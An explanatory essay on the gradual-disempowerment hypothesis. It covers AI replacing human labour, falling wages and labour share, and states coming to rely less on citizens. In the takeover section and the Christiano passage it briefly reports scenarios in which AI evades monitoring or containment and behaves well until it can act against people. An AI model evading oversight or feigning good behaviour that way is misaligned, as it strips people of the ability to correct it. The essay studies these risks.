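# Gradual disempowerment of humans by AI, and whether it could stall technological progress

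## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would it mean for progress to stall?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and decisions that keep these systems running. Influence here means people's ability, individually or together, to command resources and change outcomes. Companies, ministries and households would hand over one task after another, mostly for sensible reasons, until people could no longer steer the institutions they live under. This could happen without a machine rebelling or a group seizing power.

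Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud gave the idea its standard form in a January 2025 paper, which they revised for the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The revised paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), argues that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the large systems on which society depends, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible. It counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

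Whether a disempowered society would keep discovering and inventing things is a separate question from whether disempowerment would happen. Much of the argument for disempowerment suggests that progress would continue rather than stall.

### The argument in six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a nonprofit that gives career advice, breaks the case made by Kulveit and colleagues into six claims. In plain words they are these:

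1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly serve human interests today.
2. Several things keep them that way, among them votes, consumer demand and the systems' need for human labour and thinking.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on advanced AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which could pull the systems further from what people want.
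5. If one system drifts away from human interests, others become more likely to follow, since (for example) powerful economic actors have long influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

In defence of the opening claim, 80,000 Hours concedes that economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, but argues that they have worked in people's favour on balance, since humanity has grown far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. That seems right as a claim about the long-run average. The argument depends mostly, though, on the claim that a system will serve people less well once it depends on them less. If that is false, AI merely changes who does the work, which is no cause for alarm. The claim that drift spreads from one system to another explains why people could not simply use a government that still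 served them to repair an economy that no longer did.

80,000 Hours sketches how AI could disempower people even if the systems do as they are told. A financial firm deploys AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Their success pushes competitors to copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Signs emerge only at this stage that the systems have been pursuing measures of success, such as profit or viewing time, that do not quite match what is good for people. Each step is plausible, but it is much less clear whether the steps add up to permanent disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain how likely the various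 scenarios are.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues divide the forces that keep society's systems serving people into two kinds. Explicit control is deliberate steering, as when people vote, strike, boycott or regulate. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it depends on their work, money or consent, even when nobody is trying to steer it.

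A coffee drinker who avoids a chain because it underpays farmers, for example, or who votes for a party that promises to regulate it, is exercising explicit control. A customer who just wants coffee before work isn't trying to change how the chain behaves, but farmers grow coffee, shippers transport it and cafés open early because she will pay. She can pay because an employer needs her work, and the café also needs staff, who might quit. This arrangement meets her needs fairly well, although nobody designed it to do so.

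Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no law establishes it and no ministry is responsible for it. AI could remove it as a side effect of ordinary cost-cutting, even in a country that kept all its elections and consumer rights. Explicit control would weaken too, because much of it relies on the same dependence on people. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money that the company wants. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI can make existing faults worse by optimising more powerfully for whatever a system already rewards. For example, a media company that profits from attention at its audience's expense could use AI to do so more effectively.

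Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of decisions and resources. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or affect outcomes that matter to them. Rising household incomes would be evidence against absolute disempowerment but almost no evidence against relative disempowerment, which could happen during a long economic boom.

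Whether relative disempowerment is bad is also debatable. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems control. The worry is that people with a small and shrinking share of power would depend on the continued goodwill, or good design, of whatever holds the rest, and could do little to keep themselves from falling into poverty.

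### Takeovers and coups

Most public discussion of AI catastrophe concerns something much faster than gradual disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one feared route, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build far stronger versions of itself before people can understand it. If the AI's goals conflicted with human ones, it could limit people's chances of monitoring or containing it before it acted against them. This scenario depends on a sharp rise in capability and an AI that works against its makers. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems followed human directions throughout and improved at an unremarkable pace.

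Gradual disempowerment also differs from a coup, in which a tiny group of people uses AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours lists this danger alongside gradual disempowerment in its reading on the subject. A coup would leave some humans with more influence than anyone has ever had. In the fullest version of gradual disempowerment, even owners and presidents lose control, though some of them will gain a great deal along the way.

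These pathways call for different safeguards. Making AI models honest and controllable would do much to prevent a takeover, but could still leave a coup possible, since a plotter would want obedient machines. Limiting who may command powerful systems would hinder a plotter, but would not stop thousands of firms from automating their management because their rivals had. Gradual disempowerment might also make a coup easier, because a government that no longer needs many soldiers or clerks has fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order.

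### Earlier versions of the idea

Forster (1909) told the core of this story more than a century ago. In *The Machine Stops*, people live underground, each alone in a small room, while a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. There is no robot uprising. A Central Committee announces each new restriction, but it is only yielding to pressures whose origin nobody knows. Each worker masters one part of the Machine, but nobody understands the whole. Lecturers advise their audiences to avoid first-hand ideas. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes, and "progress had come to mean the progress of the Machine". When it breaks down, nobody can repair it, and the civilisation inside it dies.

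Forster added a loss of control without a villain, and with it a loss of knowledge. In *The Machine Stops*, the rebel Kuno also makes a point that modern writers have had to argue at length. He tells his mother that people survive only as blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". But the Machine needs competent human attendants, so it fails when they lose their competence.

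A century later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a mechanism specific to machine learning. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers it as an alternative to the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it favours goals that people can measure quickly. Persuading voters is easier than helping them work out what they believe, and reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. As the optimisation gets stronger, the measurable proxies diverge from the real aims. People fix the proxies for a while, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and must also be found by trial and error.

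*What failure looks like* calls this "going out with a whimper" and observes that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the forces at work would resemble familiar ones like corporate lobbying. The post's second half, "going out with a bang", describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well until a war or disaster makes recovery impossible, then stop behaving well. Only the first half anticipates gradual disempowerment, though the two are supposed to interact.

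In March 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, shifted the focus from measurement to competition. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario called the "production web", set in a "multipolar" world, meaning one with several powerful actors. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another until they can operate together without outside input. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can prove in court that the companies do harm, and even their own boards cannot tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as arable land and drinking water.

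Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate and keep up, but the ending is the same. He calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach its outcome no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who still arrive if one of them gets distracted and has to catch up, or if someone else takes the lead. This implies that correcting one company or AI model may achieve little while the competitive pressure remains. The stories illustrate this claim but don't prove it, because Critch chose the variations himself and could have written one in which regulators win.

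Academic philosophers approached the subject through existing harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". AI ethics researchers already study these disruptions, which include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and the displacement of workers. Kasirzadeh notes that Toby Ord, a prominent writer on existential risk, defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event, which rules out a slow one before anyone has looked at the evidence.

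Her scenario still differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues in that it ends with a breakdown, which gradual disempowerment does not require. This difference bears on the question of progress, because under gradual disempowerment the economy may run better than ever while no longer serving people.

The phrase also predates the paper that made it standard. In a February 2024 article for the Future of Life Institute, *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, Eisenpress asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem", though the headline suggests that the editors thought it was still little known.

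### Three outcomes, and what a stall would be

These stories tend to combine three outcomes: people lose influence, their shared knowledge decays, and progress stalls. Any of them could happen without the others. People could lose influence while progress continues, for example if AI laboratories produce better medicines every year but citizens have no say in what the laboratories study. People could also forget most of what they knew about medicine but keep their influence for the time being, if they can still dismiss the managers of a hospital whose AI serves them badly. And an informed electorate could stop progress while keeping human control intact, by voting to ban research altogether.

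A stall is a lasting fall in the rate of new discoveries and technologies to zero or near it, whether people or AI make them. If people discovered nothing but AI discovered a great deal, progress would not have stalled. A few slow years would not count as a stall either.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people become dispensable because AI keeps improving, and they do not predict a stall. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critical study of such scenarios, finds that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI, and objects that this is unrealistic. The two hypotheses are also in some tension, because if progress stopped early, AI might never become good enough to replace people in most roles, and people would stop losing influence.

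So predicting a stall requires a separate argument, and comparing Forster with Critch suggests where to look for one. Forster's Machine depends on human understanding and stops when that understanding is lost, whereas Critch's production web depends on nobody and grows until people are gone. The main question is which of the two AI research would resemble. If AI keeps needing knowledge that only people produce, then the decay of that knowledge (economists have modelled an extreme case, called knowledge collapse) could slow progress too. If it does not, people could become ignorant and powerless while discovery speeds up.

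The claim that such a condition would last involves two more terms, steady state and lock-in. A steady state is a condition that reproduces itself from one period to the next. In a town where nearly everyone drives, for example, few people take the bus, so the company runs few buses, so people keep driving. A steady state is stable if small disturbances die out. A fuel shortage might fill the town's buses for a month, but then people go back to driving. The town is also an example of lock-in, a state that maintains itself and is hard to leave even if people would prefer another. Most residents might prefer frequent buses, but none of them can bring that about by leaving their own car at home. Critch describes being stuck in this way as "being robust to attempts to get unstuck".

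The town can still escape, because its council could pay for half-empty buses until people changed their habits. Gradual disempowerment is more worrying than ordinary lock-in because people would also have lost control of institutions like the council. Even so, technology could keep advancing if human influence stayed near zero permanently, because machines could go on inventing. For progress to be stuck as well, something would have to keep discovery by both people and AI at a low rate, and bring it back down whenever a company, a government or an AI system stood to gain by raising it.

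## How would replacing human work reduce people's influence over the economy?

Most people influence the economy by earning money and then spending it. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for human work. If machines did most of this work, most of the money would go to somebody other than workers, and so would most of the influence over what firms produce.

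Earlier machines also replaced workers, but only in particular tasks. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide which calculations were worth doing, so workers moved from arithmetic to judgement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can increasingly do both. Displaced workers would then have fewer other jobs to move into, unless enough customers insisted on dealing with a person.

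### Four pressures towards adoption

Kulveit and colleagues describe four ordinary pressures that would push firms to hand work and decisions to AI: competition, the low cost of copying AI labour, lighter regulation of AI than of workers, and falling investment in human skills.

The competition that drives Critch's production web puts pressure on human oversight as well as jobs. Managers may be right that checking every choice of supplier or investment prevents mistakes, but still stop doing it because they lose customers to faster rivals every week, while the mistakes may never happen. There is some evidence that companies are resisting this pressure so far. A study of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in use at companies, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found simple workflows and human oversight, whereas the academic literature often features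 long autonomous runs. But caution is profitable while agents make expensive errors. The argument is that it will stop being profitable as agents improve, so companies' restraint today doesn't refute the argument.

AI labour has an advantage over human workers because it can be copied. A radiologist takes more than a decade to train, and the hundredth costs as much to train as the first. A firm with one working AI system can run a hundred copies day and night for the price of the computing power, and update them all at once. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer businesses that grow by adding copies. Copying could also weaken workers' bargaining power. A shortage of nurses can raise their pay for years because new nurses take years to train, but a shortage of AI nurses' aides would last only until somebody installed more computers.

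Regulation adds to the cost of employing people. Employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions for human workers, but not for AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" by comparison, which is overstated because liability and privacy law also apply to software. Suppose a clerk earns 50,000 a year and the employer owes another 10,000 in contributions. The employer would save 5,000 a year by replacing the clerk with an AI system that costs 55,000, even though the system costs more than the clerk's wage. This is the easiest of the four pressures for a government to change, by taxing human and AI labour more evenly.

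People start investing less in skills before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do most accounting by the time she qualifies will study something else, and an accounting firm with the same expectation will train fewer juniors. Some years later there are few good young accountants, so the AI compares well with the people available even if it has improved less than everyone expected. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It can make a mistaken forecast come true, and reversing it takes as long as training a new generation.

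### From lost wages to lost influence

A numerical example can illustrate how wages affect people's influence. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work. Suppose an economy with a labour share of 60% produces 100 units a year, measured in goods of constant value, and AI then raises output to 400.

| | Before | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 | 400 |
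| Labour share | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| All other income | 40 | 340 | 380 |

In the middle column, workers can buy as much as before, but they direct only 15% of income, down from 60%. Their spending therefore has much less influence on decisions such as whether a firm builds flats or a data centre. This is relative disempowerment, and workers would not see it in their pay. With output at 400, any labour share below 15% also leaves workers poorer than before. At 5%, for example, total wages would drop from 60 to 20, even though the economy is four times as rich.

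When workers' share of income falls, they can also lose in absolute terms, because the supply of some things people can't do without, such as land, doesn't grow with output. Suppose everybody spends a fifth of their income on land, directly or through rent. Before AI, total income is 100 and workers earn 60, so they get 60% of the land. Afterwards, total income is 400 and workers still earn 60, so they get 15%. Their wages buy as much as before on average, but only a quarter as much land. Kulveit and colleagues expect energy and raw materials to become harder to afford in the same way, while entertainment might become almost free.

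Workers also influence firms by refusing to work for them. A company with a bad reputation has to pay graduates more or manage without the best of them. Replacing staff with AI would remove that penalty. People can lose influence even without losing income, if they let an AI system choose products, suppliers or recruits.

The labour share has one serious weakness as a measure of disempowerment, because it separates workers from owners, whereas the hypothesis is about humanity losing influence to a system that no longer needs people. The 340 units of other income go at first to the human owners of firms, land and computers, and many workers own a little of this through their pensions. A falling labour share shows that people direct less of the economy through their work, but not whether they could make up for it through ownership.

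### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Rising wages may not be good evidence that AI is complementing workers and will continue to do so, as Korinek and Suh (2024) explain in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, all work consists of small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do tasks up to a certain level of complexity, which rises as automation advances, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so extra output from one is worth little without more output from the others.

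Automating some tasks has two opposing effects on the wages for those that remain. If machines learn to lay bricks and fit windows while people still do the wiring, houses become cheaper and builders put up more of them, which raises demand for electricians and their pay. But former bricklayers also retrain as electricians, which pushes pay down. When only a few tasks are left for people, too many workers crowd into them, and further automation makes the crowding worse. Eventually people are no longer scarce, so some must compete with machines on tasks that both can do, and the wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. In the model, this happens before the last task is automated.

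By contrast, investment raises wages, because more machines mean more output and more demand for work that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, starting from a labour share of 66%. They chose the 20-year and 5-year horizons to match the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

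| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

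In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse and then stay flat while output grows by 18% a year. At that rate, output grows more than fivefold in a decade, so a labour share of 20% would shrink to less than 4% and keep falling.

Even if machines never run out of tasks to learn, wages depend on how quickly machines take over those tasks. With the parameter values used in the simulations, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages stop growing at about 18%, and beyond that they collapse. Doubling the pace of automation could therefore move an economy from the best outcome for workers to the worst. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on assumed values, but the rise followed by a sharp fall comes from the structure of the model.

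Several changes to the model soften the result or make it worse. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Automating research raises both wages and the return on capital. If minerals or land are scarce, wages collapse and output eventually stagnates for lack of materials. This is different from a stall in discovery, though one could contribute to the other. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek compares the scenarios and concludes that policy has to be ready to adapt, since nobody knows which path the economy is on.

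Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to disempowerment. First, Korinek and Suh treat the set of small tasks as fixed, so a new occupation only recombines existing tasks. If people could keep finding new kinds of work that machines cannot learn, wages might never collapse. Second, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, it gains far more in profits than it loses in pay. To conclude that a wage collapse would reduce people's influence, one has to add that most real households own little capital.

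### The AI Layoff Trap

If wages fell so far that nobody could buy anything, firms would suffer too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why they might automate anyway, even if they foresaw this. In its model, identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to hand to AI. A firm that automates a task keeps all the savings in wages. The worker it lays off spends less, but her spending was spread across all the firms, so most of the lost revenue falls on its rivals.

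In their illustrative example, a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so automating a task saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the sector's goods, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or transfers. Each layoff therefore reduces the sector's sales by 35, which is half of the 70 in pay that the worker doesn't recover. With ten firms, the firm that made the layoff loses only 3.5 of those sales.

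Each additional task a firm automates also costs more to integrate than the last. A firm acting alone continues until integrating one more task costs 66.5, which is its saving minus its own small share of the lost sales. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop when the integration cost reached 35. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their own profits, and with very many firms the ratio reaches two. Workers and owners both end up worse off than if the firms had automated less.

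Even a firm that foresees the collapse in sales gains nothing by holding back, because automating up to that point is its best choice whatever the others do. More competition widens the gap, because each firm then bears less of the damage. Better AI also widens it, because each firm automates more in the hope of taking customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when they all do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would raise living standards but not change the incentive to automate. The remedy that works in their model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the firm imposes on its rivals.

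The basic model covers one sector and one period, with fixed wages, a single market price, and AI that does each task as well as a worker does. Owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and the result survives, but some conditions do break it:

- Displaced workers find new jobs that pay as well as the old ones. If the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little.
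- One firm has the whole market, and so bears the whole loss.
- All the firms make a binding agreement. An agreement among some of them only narrows the gap.

Spending by owners also narrows the gap. If owners spent half their profits on the sector's goods, the ten firms in the example would stop at about 63.6 instead of 66.5. The gap closes only if owners spend all their profits on those goods.

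Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe that their simplifications understate the problem, because in a real economy layoffs in one sector reduce sales in all the others. This seems only partly right, since money that leaves one sector is not necessarily lost. Owners who don't buy groceries may pay for factories or data centres, and somebody earns that money. Workers probably don't spend half their income on any single industry, so the illustrative values describe something closer to the whole consumer economy. The sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and the United States has seen the opposite. Popular Information, a newsletter, reported surging corporate profits for the second quarter of 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

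Avoiding the trap would not prevent disempowerment, because the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues is about who firms' customers would be, not whether there would be enough of them. If owners and AI companies spent all the money that workers used to spend, firms would keep enough sales to avoid the trap, but the economy would shift towards making what owners and AI companies wanted.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

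The best evidence on whether AI is already replacing workers comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do their tasks, and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

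Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in the July 2025 data. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, which rules out mass displacement at these firms so far.

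Firms produced the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell, and among the young they fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Layoff announcements give a different impression. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Such cuts don't explain the pattern for young workers in the payroll data, and an executive who has hired too many people has an obvious reason to attribute layoffs to AI.

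Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors responded to this in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. In the August update, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates does not change the estimated gap of about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings to find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cannot reproduce this in the payroll data.

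Other objections are stronger. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. The payroll data also show such a trend, since exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. But they had returned to their earlier position by late 2022 and then fell about 17 points below it, so the end of the boom cannot explain the whole decline. Education is a more serious objection, because when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halves to about 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is no longer statistically significant. Graduate jobs and exposed jobs are largely the same jobs, so these data cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI from other changes affecting graduates.

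The effect also looks much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, which suggests that the decline is real in office work but uncertain elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

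The lack of hiring matters more for disempowerment than the headcount, because under anticipatory disinvestment firms would stop hiring people they would otherwise have trained. Young workers who are not hired lose pay and a start in their careers, which reduces their influence. But they make up less than a tenth of the sample, and base pay has barely diverged between exposed and other jobs, so there is little sign here that workers in general are losing bargaining power.

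### The falling labour share

The US labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported by Popular Information. It was 63.9% in early 2000. The bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point. These figures cover businesses outside farming, so they are not directly comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century.

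Workers' loss is relative, because as a group they earn more than they did in 2000 but direct a smaller part of the economy. The drop in their share of output from 63.9% to 52.8% would have reduced their total pay only if output had grown by less than about 21% over that period, and it grew by far more.

AI cannot be responsible for most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, traces the decline from 65% in the early 1950s, and Fortune (2026) reported an average of 55.6% for this decade, so most of the fall came before firms used generative AI on any scale. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points to workers' bargaining position, which was briefly strong during the pandemic and has worsened markedly since. The recent drop could be an early effect of AI or, equally, an old trend continuing.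 The long decline shows that workers can lose a sixth of their share of income over 25 years without any political rupture, which makes the slow version of the disempowerment hypothesis easier to believe.

### Delegated tasks and supervised machines

The Anthropic Economic Index samples queries to the company's model Claude, matches them to occupational tasks, and sorts them by whether the AI does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine these data with the payrolls. They find that young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI. In an occupation one standard deviation above the average on this measure, employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, or 8 with more recent usage data. Where AI mostly helps the user, employment is flat or rising, and there is a small gain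 for workers over 40.

This is the most direct evidence that replacing tasks and replacing workers go together, but the index covers only one company's products and relies on Claude itself to classify the queries. It also records only that someone delegated a task, so an analyst who has Claude write a report and then rejects half of it is counted the same way as one who forwards it unread.

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies that were introducing generative AI, according to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises the results for health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. In all four industries, workers moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, now monitor a chatbot's conversations with customers instead of talking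 to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare this with machinists, who used to operate a mill by hand and now oversee a computer-controlled one.

The researchers found that AI did not make jobs consistently better or worse. Supervising a nuclear plant is interesting and well-paid work, while minding an automated machine in a factory often pays poorly. The new AI jobs vary just as widely, from tedious checks of generated text to interpreting and correcting difficult results. Employers decided which kind of job to create, and employees had considerable freedom in how they used the tools. This is some evidence against the idea that competition leaves firms no choice. However, the evidence comes from large employers in the early stages of adoption, when competitive pressure was presumably weakest, and Google helped fund the study.

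The MIT study shows that tasks changed, but not that people lost influence, because supervising can involve a lot of influence or hardly any. An insurance clerk who reads each refusal an AI drafts, and can reverse it, still decides who receives money. A clerk who has to approve a file every twenty seconds has also moved from doing the work to supervising it, but no longer makes that decision.

Which of these becomes normal depends partly on skill. Armstrong and Shah warn that supervisors need enough expertise to scrutinise what the AI produces, and that people who let AI do a task may not retain any knowledge of it. Companies have usually obtained experts by hiring beginners and letting them gain experience, but the payroll data suggest that they are hiring fewer beginners in exposed jobs. Cost also matters. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Bastani and Cachon which finds that, as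 AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to check it properly. Someone who finds only one error in ten thousand files is likely to stop looking. Figures on how often supervisors overrule the AI, and whether their decisions stand, would be a better measure of people's influence than a count of the tasks handed to AI.

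## Would governments still serve citizens whose work they did not need?

A government could make up for falling wages by taxing whoever owns the AI and sharing out the money. Whether it would do so depends on why governments look after their citizens. One reason is that citizens can vote them out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it may matter even more that states cannot function without their citizens' taxes, work, compliance and military service. AI could eventually supply or replace all four.

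### What states need from people

The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed and argued that rulers became more responsive because they relied on the people they ruled. A king who wanted a motivated army drawn from the whole population, or a workforce that could compete with his neighbours', had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Autocrats have needed capable citizens too. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within about two generations.

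Taxes are the easiest of these needs to measure. Taxes on labour, including social contributions, made up 51.2% of all tax revenue in the European Union in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Data on Taxation Trends*. Taxes on consumption brought in 26.9%, much of it from people spending their wages, and taxes on capital brought in 21.9%. Governments relied on labour taxes even more in 2024 (European Commission, 2026). If labour taxes disappeared, governments would have to more than triple their revenue from capital to fill the gap, even if consumption taxes held steady. AI might make profits large enough for that, but a government funded by the profits of a few companies has less reason to care whether millions of people are healthy and skilled enough to earn a living.

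States also need people to carry out the work of government. A benefits officer can decide that a late form is excusable, and thousands of small decisions like this keep the law tolerable. Even a well-meaning government would find AI systems attractive, because they could process claims faster and more consistently and would not take bribes or build up their own power base.

Governments also depend on citizens' compliance, which is harder to see because most people pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to. A government that many citizens consider unfair becomes expensive to run because it has to force more of them to comply, and no state could afford to force everyone. Cheap automated surveillance would reduce that cost.

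The need for soldiers and police limits even totalitarian rulers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and if a ruler mistreats the population they come from, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow him. With autonomous weapons, a ruler would not depend on soldiers' willingness to obey, and surveillance systems might identify a protest's organisers before it took place. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to speed up this shift to AI, much as competition does among firms.

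These needs would probably not disappear at the same time. A state might stop depending on taxes on wages long before it could do without human soldiers. Oil-producing states are already in roughly this position, so they are the closest thing to a test of the argument.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, build their case on that comparison. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes from its people. Many such countries suffer from a "resource curse", meaning that their citizens end up poorer or less free than the country's wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine think advanced AI resembles oil more than it resembles the steam engine, because a few companies and states would control it and could earn money from it without most of the population. Their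 argument runs as follows:

1. AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, so firms stop hiring.
2. Governments come to live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and collect little from wages.
3. Schools, roads and safety nets stop paying for themselves, because a better-educated citizen no longer brings in more tax.
4. Governments therefore spend less on people and more on whatever makes AI more productive. A country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income might lose ground to rivals that did not.
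5. People without earnings have little to bargain with and must rely on the goodwill of those who control the AI.

A common objection is that some jobs are safe because customers will insist on a person. Drago and Laine respond that parents may well prefer human teachers, but somebody has to pay for the school, and the state would no longer gain by doing so.

The fourth step is the least secure, because governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay them, such as hospice patients. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist an incentive for a long time, but they expect incentives to shape societies in the long run. They also think this curse would be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could take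 over those jobs too.

One proposed warning sign is that the revenue of ordinary states starts to look like that of rentier states. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. AI profits would show up first in corporate income tax, which in 2023 accounted for only 11.9% of tax revenue on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. The sign had not appeared by 2024, as European governments were leaning more on labour taxes.

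### Does oil hold back democracy?

The classic statistical test is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and rated each country's political system from 0 to 10. He then tested whether countries whose fuel exports were large relative to their economy were less democratic five years later, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the calendar year, and how democratic each country already was.

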